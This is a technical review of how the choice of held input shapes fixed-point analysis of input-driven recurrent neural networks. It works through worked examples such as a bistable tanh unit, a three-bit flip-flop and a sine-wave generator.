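# Choosing input conditions for fixed-point analysis of input-driven recurrent networks

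## Why a fixed point depends on the input

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Such networks transcribe speech and classify text, and neuroscientists train them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, but it doesn't show how the network produces them. Fixed-point analysis is one way to find out. It treats the trained network as a dynamical system, finds states that do not change from one step to the next, and examines how the network behaves near them. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed the numerical method that later work builds on and tested it on networks of 100 to 1,000 units.

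Before the search can start, somebody has to decide what input the network receives during it. The update has the form

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)),

where h is the state (n numbers), x is the current input (d numbers) and F stands for the whole computation of one step, whatever the architecture. A network of this kind is input-driven: its next state depends on the current state and on the current input together. A fixed point ought to be a state that the update leaves unchanged. But h = F(h, x) is a set of n equations in n + d unknowns, and a state that satisfies it for one x will in general fail it for another. While the network reads a sentence, x changes at every step, so a state that stood still at one word moves at the next. The network has no fixed points of its own until someone supplies an x. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification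 RNNs*, call the definition "inherently x-dependent" for this reason, and then restrict themselves to zero input.

### Freezing the input

The solution is to choose one input value, called the input condition, and hold it constant forever. This turns the network into a self-contained dynamical system, called a frozen-input system. Each possible input value gives its own frozen-input system, and the usual terms, such as "fixed point", apply to one of these systems at a time.

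A fixed point under the input x is a state h* with h* = F(h*, x). A slow point is a state that the update changes only slightly, but does change. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby states converge. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others. Sussillo and Barak point out that a saddle with a single repelling direction can gather states from a large region and send them to two different attractors. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the fixed points as a parameter varies, here the held input.

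Zero is an input condition like any other, and its meaning depends on how the designer coded the inputs. Suppose a network receives a signal that takes the values 0 and 1. If the designer subtracts 1 from the signal, so that it takes the values −1 and 0, and adjusts the network's bias (the constant added inside each unit) to compensate, the network runs exactly as before on every sequence. But zero input now gives the frozen-input system that an input of 1 gave before. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) also treats a bias and a static input as interchangeable in large random networks. For some weight strengths, a static input turns the chaotic motion of these networks, in which the state never settles, into convergence on a stable fixed point. For others, a network that is stable without input becomes chaotic with it.

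### Finding the points

Running a frozen-input system forward will usually find its attractors, because the state converges on them unaided. It will not find saddles. Sussillo and Barak therefore minimise a speed function. For a network with discrete steps it reads

q(h; x) = ½ ‖h − F(h, x)‖²,

half the squared distance that the state travels in one step under the input x. It equals zero at fixed points and nowhere else. An optimiser starts from some state and changes h so as to lower q, while x stays at its stated value. The function cannot even be evaluated without an input: in Reverse Engineering Neural Networks' *Source code for renn.rnn.fixed_points*, part of a software library for this kind of analysis, the speed function takes the state and the input as its two arguments.

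Since q can have many minima, the analyst repeats the search from many starting states, normally drawn from the visited states, which are those the network passes through while it performs its task. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, started from 10,000 visited states. Aitken and colleagues also added random noise to their starting states to sample the surroundings better. Whether a minimum counts as a fixed point depends partly on the threshold chosen for q. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, accepted any minimum with q below 10⁻⁸ and got similar results with other thresholds. They divide the squared distance by the number of units to get q, whereas Sussillo and Barak divide it by two,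 so thresholds from different papers are not directly comparable.

Sussillo and Barak wrote their equations in continuous time, but most networks in machine learning take discrete steps. *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) notes that, under a constant input x, both versions of the standard architecture have the same fixed points, which are the solutions of r = f(Wr + x). Here r is the vector of unit activities, W is the recurrent weights and f is the activation function. The stability of a fixed point can differ between the two versions, because a discrete step can overshoot it.

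### The linear approximation around a pair

Near a fixed point the analyst replaces F by a linear system. The approximation needs an expansion point, which is a pair: a state h* and an input x*. To first order,

h(t) ≈ F(h*, x*) + J_rec (h(t−1) − h*) + J_inp (x(t) − x*).

The recurrent Jacobian, J_rec, is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state, and the input Jacobian, J_inp, is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the input. If h* is a fixed point under x*, then F(h*, x*) = h*, and the formula describes how a displacement from h* changes over time. At a slow point, the difference F(h*, x*) − h* is small but not zero, and it acts like a weak constant input. Sussillo and Barak found it negligible in practice.

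The choice of x* most plainly affects the last term, J_inp (x(t) − x*). This term is zero when the network receives exactly the input that the analyst held fixed during the search. With x* = 0 it becomes J_inp x(t), so every nonzero input is treated as a perturbation, even if it is ordinary for the task. The further the real inputs lie from x*, the more the approximation depends on this term, which is accurate only for small displacements. Less visibly, the choice of x* also determines where h* lies, and since both Jacobians are evaluated at (h*, x*), a different x* generally gives different matrices.

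The eigenvectors of J_rec give the directions, or modes, along which a small displacement keeps its direction and only changes in size. Each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ. Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert this into a time by setting |λ|^t equal to e^(−t/τ), which gives

τ = 1 / |log |λ||,

with the natural logarithm. This is the relaxation time of the mode when |λ| is below 1: after τ steps the displacement has shrunk to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps, 0.99 about 100, and 0.999 about 1,000. When |λ| exceeds 1 the same formula gives the time over which the displacement grows.

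The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system and its linearisation behave in qualitatively the same way in some neighbourhood of a hyperbolic fixed point (cited in Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021, *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*). In a discrete-time network, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the linearisation has magnitude exactly 1. The theorem applies to one frozen-input system at a time, and it does not give the size of the neighbourhood.

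### One unit, worked by hand

A single unit that feeds back onto itself is enough to show all this. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, built a recurrent cell on the principle. At zero input their cell has one stable state if the feedback weight is at most 1 and two if it is larger, and the choice between the two stores a memory that does not fade. Take a weight of 2, leave out the cell's gates, and write u for the input:

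h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + u).

The recurrent Jacobian is now a single number, the slope of the right-hand side with respect to h. At a fixed point tanh(2h + u) equals h, so the slope is 2(1 − h²). The fixed point is stable if the slope lies between −1 and 1, the criterion that *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) applies to a one-dimensional map of average activity. Solving h = tanh(2h + u) numerically for five values of u gives:

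| Held input u | Lower attractor | Its relaxation time (steps) | Unstable point | Upper attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.958 |
| 0.3 | −0.908 | 1.0 | −0.311 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | 3.0 | −0.585 | 0.986 |
| 0.53 | −0.738 | 10.8 | −0.674 | 0.987 |
| 0.6 | none | – | none | 0.989 |

At u = 0, the fixed points are symmetric, with two attractors and an unstable point between them, where the slope is 2. As u increases, the upper attractor barely moves, but the lower attractor and the unstable point approach each other. The lower attractor also attracts more weakly, and its relaxation time rises from about half a step to almost eleven steps. The lower attractor and the unstable point merge and vanish at some u between 0.53 and 0.6, in a saddle-node (or fold) bifurcation.

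The critical value follows from two conditions. The state must be a fixed point, which after applying the inverse of tanh to both sides means u = artanh(h) − 2h. And at the merger the slope must equal 1, since it is below 1 at the attractor and above 1 at the unstable point. From 2(1 − h²) = 1 comes h = ±1/√2, or about ±0.707. Putting h = −1/√2 into the expression for u gives

u = √2 − artanh(1/√2) = 1.414 − 0.881 ≈ 0.533.

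Because tanh is an odd function, the same thing happens to the upper attractor at u = −0.533. The unit therefore has three fixed points for |u| below 0.533 and one for |u| above it. At the critical value, the eigenvalue is exactly 1, so the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply. *Dynamics of Random Neural Networks with Bistable Units* (2014) derives such a limit differently, using the equation x − s tanh(x) = η, whose solutions appear and vanish at the local maximum and minimum of the left-hand side. Setting s = 2, η = u and x = 2h + u gives the unit above, and the maximum and minimum are then ±0.533.

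The fixed points form a single S-shaped curve when plotted against u, given by u = artanh(h) − 2h. This curve is the simplest case of an input-conditioned fixed-point manifold, the curve or surface that fixed points trace as the held input varies. An analyst who looks only at u = 0 finds just three points on the curve.

Which attractor the unit occupies depends on its past. If the state starts at −0.958 and u rises slowly, the state follows the lower branch up to about −0.707 and then jumps to the upper one. If u then falls, the state stays on the upper branch until u reaches −0.533. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) demonstrates this hysteresis in a similar self-connected neuron by ramping its bias up and then down.

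At u = 0.6 the attractor is gone, but the speed q still has a local minimum near h = −0.741, where the state moves by only 0.034 per step. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum the ghost of a fixed point. A unit that starts at −0.958 when the input switches to 0.6 takes twelve steps to become positive, most of them near the ghost. It therefore stays negative forever if the input alternates between 0.6 and −0.6 at every step.

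A linear approximation of the unit can also miss the disappearance of an attractor. Around the pair h* = −0.958, x* = 0, the recurrent Jacobian is 0.166 and the input Jacobian, 1 − h², is 0.083. Under a constant input u, the linear system settles at a displacement of 0.083u / (1 − 0.166), or about 0.1u. For u = 0.3 this predicts an attractor at −0.928, tolerably close to the true one at −0.908. For u = 0.6 it predicts an attractor at −0.898, but the unit has no attractor below zero. Refining the search at zero input would not correct this error, because a linear system with its eigenvalue below 1 has exactly one fixed point for every constant input.

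### The choices

An analyst can set the input to zero, as Sussillo and Barak did for networks driven by brief pulses, because they were interested in the long-term behaviour between pulses. Where a steady input determines which behaviour the network should produce, the natural choice is to hold the input at each of its values in turn. Sussillo and Barak did this for a network that generates sine waves, whose fixed points did not exist without the input. A network that performs several tasks may receive a context signal that identifies the current task, and Smith and colleagues expand around the value of that signal when there is one and around zero otherwise. If the input differs between periods of a trial, the analyst can search each period separately. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) looks for slow points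 in two memory periods, under the constant fixation input that the network receives there. When the inputs come from a finite set of symbols, the analyst can give each symbol its own map and treat the running network as a system that switches between these maps, as Ashwin and Ceni (2023) do in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*.

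## Zero input for networks driven by brief pulses

Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points in three networks. Two of them, a three-bit memory and a moving average, receive simple pulses, so Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero to study what these networks do between pulses. They kept the input only for the third network, a sine-wave generator.

### The three-bit flip-flop

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit until a signal changes it. Sussillo and Barak trained a network with three input channels and three outputs to act as three flip-flops. Each channel is zero most of the time and carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1 at random moments. Each output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its matching channel and ignore the other two channels. Three bits have 2³ = 8 combinations, so the network needs eight memories.

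The network had 1,000 units with random connections. Training changed only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the units, so training also changed the recurrent dynamics. Setting the input to zero removes the pulses but keeps this feedback as part of F.

Sussillo and Barak ran the network through every transition between memories, drew 600 states at random from the trajectories, and minimised q starting from each. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Two have four repelling directions each and no obvious function. The remaining 16 are saddles with a single repelling direction.

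For comparison, three independent copies of the single unit from the previous section have 3³ = 27 fixed points at zero input, because each copy has two attractors and one unstable point. These 27 points form a cube, with 8 attractors at the corners, 12 saddles with one repelling direction on the edges, 6 saddles with two on the faces, and a point with three in the centre. The trained network has almost the same number of fixed points but arranges them differently, with more than 12 saddles that have one repelling direction. Sussillo and Barak observed that two of its attractors can have more than one saddle between them.

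The eight attractors recur in other networks. In *FixedPointFinder*, a paper on a software toolbox, Golub and Sussillo (2018) found them in an LSTM, a gated network, with only 16 units. In *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023), every network whose validation error fell below 0.01 had them. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on the task, across four architectures. The example they show has eight attractors and saddles with one, two and three repelling directions, the same types as in the cube. After excluding the networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10%), they found that the pattern of which fixed points lead to which others was very similar across architectures. They extend Sussillo and Barak's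 rule for the input to other tasks by setting time-varying inputs to zero and keeping steady inputs at their value.

### The pulse and the relaxation after it

During a transition between two memories, the state moves under F(h, u) while the pulse lasts, where u is the pulse value, and then relaxes under F(h, 0). The 26 fixed points belong only to the second of these frozen-input systems.

To find out what the saddles do, Sussillo and Barak took the transition from the memory (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and varied the pulse amplitude in small steps from 0 to 1. After a weak pulse, the state returned to the old memory. As the amplitude rose, the state came closer to a saddle, until at some amplitude it went on to the new memory instead. The saddle attracts along 999 directions, and the states that converge on it form a boundary between those that relax to the old memory and those that relax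 to the new one. To switch memories, the pulse only has to carry the state across this boundary.

The zero-input analysis locates this boundary but does not show how strong a pulse must be to cross it, which depends on how long the pulse lasts. In the single unit, h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + u), the boundary at zero input is h = 0. If the unit starts at its lower attractor, −0.958, a one-step pulse takes it to tanh(−1.92 + u), so the amplitude must exceed about 1.92. A two-step pulse needs an amplitude of about 1.21, and a three-step pulse about 0.96. As the pulse gets longer, the required amplitude falls toward 0.533, the value at which the lower attractor disappears under a constant input.

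Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, add the effect of the pulse to the zero-input analysis. For each attractor, they compute the shortest distance to the basin of another attractor (the set of states that converge to it) and call this distance the excitability threshold. A second version of the threshold considers only states that the task's inputs can reach, because in a network with hundreds of units, no input pushes the state along most of the directions out of a basin. They estimate the directions in which inputs do push the state by recording the difference between the states before and after each pulse.

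They also designed a two-unit network for two bits, in which each unit feeds back onto itself with weight 3 and receives its own pulses with weight 6. If the units do not interact, a pulse of +1 to a unit near −1 changes the argument of its tanh from about −3 to about +3, which moves the unit close to the opposite attractor in a single step. A unit already near +1 stays there because tanh is saturated. At zero input this network has nine fixed points, four of them attractors. By Ceni and colleagues' formula for the fold bifurcation, a unit with feedback weight 3 keeps both attractors only while its constant input is below about 1.30 in size. A pulse held constant on the first channel contributes 6, so the first unit would have one fixed point and the second would still have three. The network would then have only two attractors and could not retain the old value of the first bit.

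In a trained network with 500 units, Ceni and colleagues found that the fixed points lay in a plane and that the state stayed near it most of the time. Pulses drove the state out of the plane, and the switches took place in three dimensions. The zero-input analysis also explained an error that was not visible in the average performance. One trained network had two more attractors than the task required. When the state moved to one of these, the output was (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1).

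### A plane of slow points

Sussillo and Barak's other pulse-driven network had 100 units and computed a moving average. One input channel carried one-second pulses with random values between −1 and 1, spaced 5 to 30 seconds apart, and the network had to output the average of the last two. A value of 0 on this channel could mean a pulse of size 0 or no pulse, so a second channel carried a 1 during every pulse and 0 otherwise. "Zero input" means both channels are at zero.

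To compute the average, the network must store two continuous values. A designer might give it a plane attractor, a two-dimensional surface on which every point is a stable fixed point. Training produced an approximation of this, a surface of slow points that each have two eigenvalues near zero and 98 modes that decay quickly. (In continuous time, an eigenvalue near zero marks a mode that barely grows or decays, like an eigenvalue near 1 in a discrete network.) The surface contained only two fixed points. The first attracted along both directions of the surface, and the second attracted along one direction and repelled along the other. Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds without input to make the drift between them visible. The network loses its stored values over that time, but the task never requires it to hold them for more than 30 seconds. Its behaviour under permanent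 zero input would therefore be misleading here, and the slow points describe the memory better than the fixed points do.

The next test was whether linear systems around the slow points could replace the network. At each time step, the substitute found the nearest of 2,000 slow points and applied the linear approximation there, including the small constant term. The comparison with the full network covered the 20 seconds after a pulse, when the newest pulse value has to become the stored "last" value and the previous "last" value has to become the "one before last". The mean squared error between substitute and network was 0.0067 for the first change and 0.074 for the second. These correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, on a scale where pulses range from −1 to 1. So the substitute reproduces the storage of the new value well, but the shift of the old value only roughly.

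Neither figure covers the pulse. Because the input was strong, Sussillo and Barak simulated the one-second pulse with the full network and started the substitute from the state at the end of the pulse. They mention analyzing periods when the input varies as a possible extension of their method.

Smith and colleagues included the pulses when they tested linear approximations of a network with three bits of memory. They expanded around zero input and used the input Jacobian to account for each pulse. When they ran the linear systems forward for many steps, the error accumulated until the trajectory diverged from the network's, so they had to restart from the network's true state at every step. They averaged the error over all time steps, so their result doesn't show how much of it arose during pulses.

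There is still a good case for zero input in these tasks, because the training error depends mainly on the network's state between pulses. The moving-average network had a target only for a short period before the next pulse. In the one-bit flip-flop of *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), the error counts only from the end of a delay after each pulse until the next pulse begins.

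### Zero depends on the coding

The earlier example of a signal recoded from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0 is a special case of a general rule. In the usual architectures, the input x enters each unit through a weighted sum plus a bias:

F(h, x) = f(Wh + W_in x + b).

Suppose the designer adds a constant vector c to every input, so that the network receives x′ = x + c, and changes the bias to b′ = b − W_in c. Then

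W_in x′ + b′ = W_in x + W_in c + b − W_in c = W_in x + b.

The network therefore runs exactly as before, but setting x′ = 0 gives

f(Wh + b − W_in c) = F(h, −c),

which is the original network with its input held at −c. The argument also holds for gated networks, provided that the designer adjusts the bias of every gate.

If the single unit's input codes "no pulse" as 1 instead of 0, and a bias of −1 compensates, the unit becomes h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + x′ − 1) and stores a bit exactly as before. But at x′ = 0 it receives a constant −1, well beyond the limit of −0.533, and has a single fixed point at about −0.995. An analyst who used this input would wrongly conclude that the unit has no memory. The correct choice is x′ = 1, which now means "no pulse", so it is safer to define the input condition by its role in the task than by the number zero.

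The bias must stay in the map when the input is set to zero. By the same algebra, removing it would be equivalent to adding a constant input of −b to every unit. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) removes the input and the noise but keeps the bias when searching for fixed points.

The choice of input would matter less in a linear network. *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (2025) shows that adding a constant input b to the linear system ż = Az moves the fixed point from 0 to −A⁻¹b and leaves all eigenvalues unchanged. The exception is when A has an eigenvalue of zero, because a constant input can then cause unlimited drift. The moving-average network comes close to this exception. If a mode decays at a rate of 0.001 per second, a constant input of 0.01 along it moves the fixed point by 0.01/0.001 = 10, far beyond the values the network has to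 store. A surface of slow points can therefore disappear under a change of input that would hardly affect a strongly attracting memory.

### Which zero the network receives

In flip-flop tasks, the network receives zero input most of the time. Ceni and colleagues presented a pulse on 10% of steps. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), each channel has a 5% chance of a pulse at every step, so in a three-bit task all three channels are at zero on about 86% of steps (0.95³). This share falls as channels are added. With 14 channels it is below half, although zero is still the most common input.

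In other cases, zero is the average input. Smith and colleagues give this as their reason for expanding around it. Many designers also subtract the mean from each input channel before training, which makes the average zero. The linear approximation supports using the average when x varies only a little around its mean x̄. The term J_inp (x − x̄) then averages to zero, so the mean step of the network equals F(h, x̄) up to second-order terms. This argument fails for large inputs. Suppose the single unit receives +2 or −2 at random with equal probability. The average is zero, and at zero input the unit has two permanent memories. But under the random inputs it holds no memory for long, because two equal inputs in a row set its sign regardless of its earlier state. After two inputs of −2, for example, the state lies below −0.96 from any starting point between −1 and 1.

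The most common input can also differ from the average input. Both are zero when there are equal numbers of +1 and −1 pulses. Smith and colleagues, however, coded the inputs −1, 0 and +1 as [1, 0], [0, 0] and [0, 1], so that the network would not have to process them nonlinearly. The absence of a pulse is still coded as zero, but the average of each component is slightly positive.

Finally, some networks never receive zero input. The sine-wave generator receives steady inputs between about 0.25 and 1.25, and networks that read text receive a word at every step. The equation h = F(h, 0) may still have solutions in such a network, but the network was never trained on zero input, so the solutions may play no part in the task. An analyst who uses them needs separate evidence that the network's dynamics under its real inputs resemble those at zero.

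## Constant inputs that select a behaviour

In some tasks the input stays constant throughout each trial, and its value specifies which behaviour the network should produce. The frozen-input system is then an exact description of the network during the trial. The remaining question is how the results for different input values relate to one another.

### The sine-wave generator

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 tanh units to produce a sine wave of amplitude 1 whose frequency depends on a constant input. The single input channel stays at one of 51 values, the j-th being j/51 + 0.25, and each value has its own target frequency. These frequencies rise in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, so the periods range from about 63 time units down to about 10. At the start of each training batch, they added the desired sine wave to the constant input to bring the network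 into a suitable state, but the trained network needs only the constant input.

They started the fixed-point search from states on the 51 oscillations and put the matching constant into the speed function q each time. For every input they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state traces out. These points do not exist without the input, but the network must have some fixed point without it. Under a constant input u, a fixed point of this network solves

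h = W tanh(h) + W_in u + b,

and because tanh is bounded, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution for every u. A thorough search at u = 0 would therefore succeed, though at an input outside the training range.

At each of the 51 points, the linearised system has 198 attracting directions and two repelling ones. The repelling directions correspond to a pair of complex eigenvalues, a + ib and a − ib. In continuous time, a displacement in their plane grows in proportion to e^(at) and rotates at b radians per unit time, so b predicts the frequency of the output. The predicted frequency agreed closely with the target frequency for all 51 inputs.

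This agreement was not guaranteed, because a linear approximation is only sure to hold near the fixed point, and the state circles at a distance from it. Sussillo and Barak therefore compared the linear and quadratic terms of the Taylor expansion and found that the linear term was at least twice as large for all 51 trajectories. A quadratic term half the size of the linear one is still a considerable correction, so this check alone would not establish the frequency, and the match between b and the target is better evidence.

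For the four slowest oscillations, they found a second fixed point outside the loop. They set it aside because the other 47 oscillations had only the point in the middle. There is probably a third point as well, because a network of this form has an odd number of fixed points unless one of them is exactly at a bifurcation (a single unit, for example, has one or three). The search started from the oscillations and probably did not reach the third point. The two outer points presumably merge and vanish as the input rises. If either is stable, a network that starts close enough to it will settle there and produce no rhythm. The trained network oscillates from its usual starting state, which supports ignoring the outer points.

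### From a growing spiral to a steady rhythm

With a positive real part a, the linear system spirals outwards forever. In the network, tanh saturates and stops the growth, so the output keeps a constant amplitude. The state follows a limit cycle, a closed trajectory that attracts nearby trajectories. The linear system can give the cycle's approximate frequency but not its size.

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, turn this into a general objection. A sine-wave generator needs a periodic orbit, but the region around a hyperbolic fixed point where the linear approximation is valid cannot contain one. They re-analysed a generator with 100 units under constant input and again found an unstable fixed point with one complex pair of unstable eigenvalues. They then followed the curved two-dimensional surface along which states leave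 the fixed point and fitted polynomial equations of motion on it. These equations have a limit cycle that attracts all trajectories on the surface. With the input set for 1.9 Hz, the cycle runs at 1.92 Hz in the fitted model and 1.91 Hz in the full network. The fixed point lies inside the cycle because a closed trajectory in a plane, or on a surface that can be flattened into one, always surrounds at least one fixed point.

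The surface changes smoothly with the input, so Marraffa and colleagues could fit a single polynomial model with the input as an additional variable. The model's frequencies match the network's to within about 0.1. It predicts individual trajectories less well, with a normalised error of about 0.5 in their sine-wave example, possibly because a small error in frequency builds up into a large error in phase.

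For a constant input to produce oscillation, training has to make the fixed point unstable. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) followed an LSTM as it learned to generate sine waves from a constant input. The network started with a stable fixed point, but during training a complex pair of eigenvalues crossed into the unstable region and a periodic solution appeared. This is a Hopf bifurcation (in discrete time, a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation). An orthogonal network cannot go through this bifurcation because its weights keep every eigenvalue at magnitude 1.

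Finding the fixed points behind a rhythm does not always require a matching constant input. For a network that switches between beta and gamma rhythms, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* searched with the input off, starting near the time-averaged activity of each rhythm. This is a sensible starting point because the average of a roughly circular trajectory lies close to its centre. Turning the input off suits a rhythm that continues without it, but not the sine-wave generator, where the input sets the frequency.

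### How a fixed point moves with the input

As the input u varies, the fixed point traces an input-conditioned fixed-point manifold, here a curve h*(u). Its slope follows from the definition. Every point on the curve satisfies

h*(u) = F(h*(u), u).

Differentiating both sides with respect to u gives

dh*/du = J_rec dh*/du + J_inp,

because u affects F both directly and through h*. Collecting the terms in dh*/du and inverting the matrix in front of them gives

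dh*/du = (I − J_rec)⁻¹ J_inp,

where I is the identity matrix and both Jacobians are evaluated at (h*(u), u). With several input channels, the same expression is a matrix with one column per channel. *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* arrives at this matrix for the standard architecture by linearising the fixed-point equation. In its notation, with G for the diagonal matrix of the units' gains, the matrix reads [I − GW]⁻¹G.

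The formula fails when I − J_rec has no inverse, which happens exactly when J_rec has an eigenvalue of 1. If J_rec has a full set of eigenvectors, the formula divides the component of J_inp along each one by 1 − λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. A mode with λ = 0.9 therefore multiplies the effect of the input by 10, and a mode with λ = 0.99 multiplies it by 100. At λ = 1 the division is impossible, and either the curve turns back on itself, as at a fold, or the fixed point is not isolated.

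The derivation doesn't assume stability, so the formula also holds for saddles and for the unstable points of the sine-wave generator. It still holds when a fixed point loses stability through a complex pair of eigenvalues, because both have magnitude 1 at the crossing but neither equals 1. The fixed point then moves smoothly through the bifurcation.

For the single tanh unit, with J_rec = 2(1 − h²) and J_inp = 1 − h², the formula becomes (1 − h²)/(2h² − 1). At u = 0 it gives the following slopes, which we can use to predict the fixed points at u = 0.3 by linear extrapolation.

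| Fixed point at u = 0 | J_rec | J_inp | Slope | Predicted at u = 0.3 | True at u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.958 | 0.166 | 0.083 | 0.10 | −0.928 | −0.908 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.300 | −0.311 |
| 0.958 | 0.166 | 0.083 | 0.10 | 0.987 | 0.978 |

The unstable point moves ten times as fast as the attractors and in the opposite direction to the input, so it meets the lower attractor as u rises. At u = 0.53, just before they merge, the slope at the lower attractor has risen from 0.10 to about 5. When they merge, h² equals ½, so the denominator is zero and the slope is infinite.

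The formula can also be used to check the search in a trained network. The sine-wave generator's inputs are only 1/51 apart, so the slope at one fixed point should predict the next one well. If the search finds a point far from the prediction, that point is probably on another branch, such as the outer points at the four slowest frequencies.

### A stored line and an input-traced curve

Analysts usually plot fixed points in the two or three directions along which the state varies most. A row of points in such a plot is a line attractor if all the points belong to the system with one constant input, and the network can then stay at any of them. If each point belongs to a different input, the network can stay at a given point only while it receives the matching input.

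A linear unit shows how similar the two can look:

h(t) = a h(t−1) + u.

With a = 0.5, the unit has one fixed point for each input, at 2u, so inputs from −1 to 1 give fixed points that cover the segment from −2 to 2. With a = 1 and u = 0, every value of h is a fixed point, including all of that segment. If the input returns to zero, the unit with a = 0.5 loses half of its value at every step and has 0.1% left after ten steps, while the unit with a = 1 keeps its value. Under a constant input of 0.1, the unit with a = 1 has no fixed point. Its value grows by 0.1 at every step, which is how a line attractor accumulates evidence.

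The recurrent Jacobian distinguishes a line attractor from an input-traced curve in a network of any size. Let v be the direction along the row of fixed points. On a line attractor the input is the same everywhere, so differentiating h* = F(h*, u) along the line gives J_rec v = v, and v is an eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue 1. On an input-traced curve the same step gives J_rec v + J_inp = v, so v is not an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 unless the input Jacobian is zero there. The slope formula therefore fails along a direction that stores a value.

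A simulation gives the same answer with less algebra. The analyst starts the network from several points of the row, applies the same constant input each time, and checks whether the states stay apart or converge.

In practice the difference is one of degree. With a = 0.99 the linear unit has a single fixed point per input, but its relaxation time is about 100 steps, so it loses less than 10% of its value in a ten-step trial. Trained line and ring attractors are also imperfect. Marraffa and colleagues examined a 256-unit network that remembers an angle, with the inputs set as they are during the memory period. The ring that earlier work had described contained two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, with slow motion between them, so the network holds most angles only for a limited time. They argue that this is expected because small changes to a network destroy an exact continuum of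 fixed points.

When the curve of fixed points traced by varying the input has several branches, the network can stay on the same branch after the input is removed, but it does not retain the input's value. For example, if the single tanh unit receives 0.6 or 0.7 for long enough and then zero, it settles at 0.958, on the upper branch, in both cases.

Some networks compute their output using only such a curve. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) trained networks that receive a constant number x and have to output sin(x) or tanh(x) at the end of the trial. The state settles near a fixed point that depends on x, and the output weights convert the state into the answer. The network doesn't need to store x, because the input is present throughout the trial.

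Eckstein and Srinivasan's results also show that a matching input may not be enough to place the fixed points correctly. They trained the networks with random noise inside the activation function, and the networks then performed best with about that much noise and worse with none. This happens because some units operate near the threshold of a rectifier, a function that passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The rectifier cuts off the negative half of the noise, which raises the average activity by about 0.04 for a unit exactly at the threshold and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They computed the fixed points for each x with and without this effect (with noise, "fixed point" means the average state around which the network fluctuates). The shift between the two, passed through the output weights, closely tracked the error the network made at each x when they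 removed the noise. A noise-free search therefore finds a slightly displaced curve of fixed points in these networks.

The quantity held constant can also come from inside the network. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that processes a fixed set of image features over 50 internal steps. Its 4,096 units also use a memory of their own past activity, which changes at every step. Hannagan held the features and the memory at their values from a given step and iterated the remaining map. The iteration converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, always to an attracting fixed point, and restarts from 3,456 other states revealed no second one. As the memory changes, the fixed point moves, and the state follows one step behind. The state's mean distance was 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

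An untrained version of the classifier also had an attracting fixed point at every step, so the attraction came from the architecture, and the existence of this curve is little evidence of what the classifier learned. The locations of the fixed points are more informative. After the first step, a simple linear classifier applied to the fixed point correctly identified the image's class, out of 50, in 82% of cases.

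### Comparing input-dependent fixed points across architectures

The fixed points of a single trained network may depend on its architecture or on chance, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues included a discrete-time version of the sine-wave task in their comparison of four architectures. The constant input x lies between 0 and 1, and the frequency is 0.04x + 0.01. Counted in cycles per step, this ranges from one cycle every 100 steps to one every 20. Zero input specifies the slowest wave, so a search only at zero would find one correct fixed point and miss all the others.

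They trained 30 copies of each of 96 configurations, which differed in architecture, activation function, size and regularisation. LSTMs with rectifier activations did not learn the task, and excluding them leaves 2,520 networks. For each input frequency they found a single fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with one mildly unstable pair of complex eigenvalues. In a discrete-time network, such a pair rotates the displacement from the fixed point by a fixed angle at every step, 3.6 degrees for the slowest wave and 18 for the fastest. The angle generally agreed well with the commanded frequency. They attribute the small remaining differences, which depended systematically on the architecture, to the terms that the linear approximation omits.

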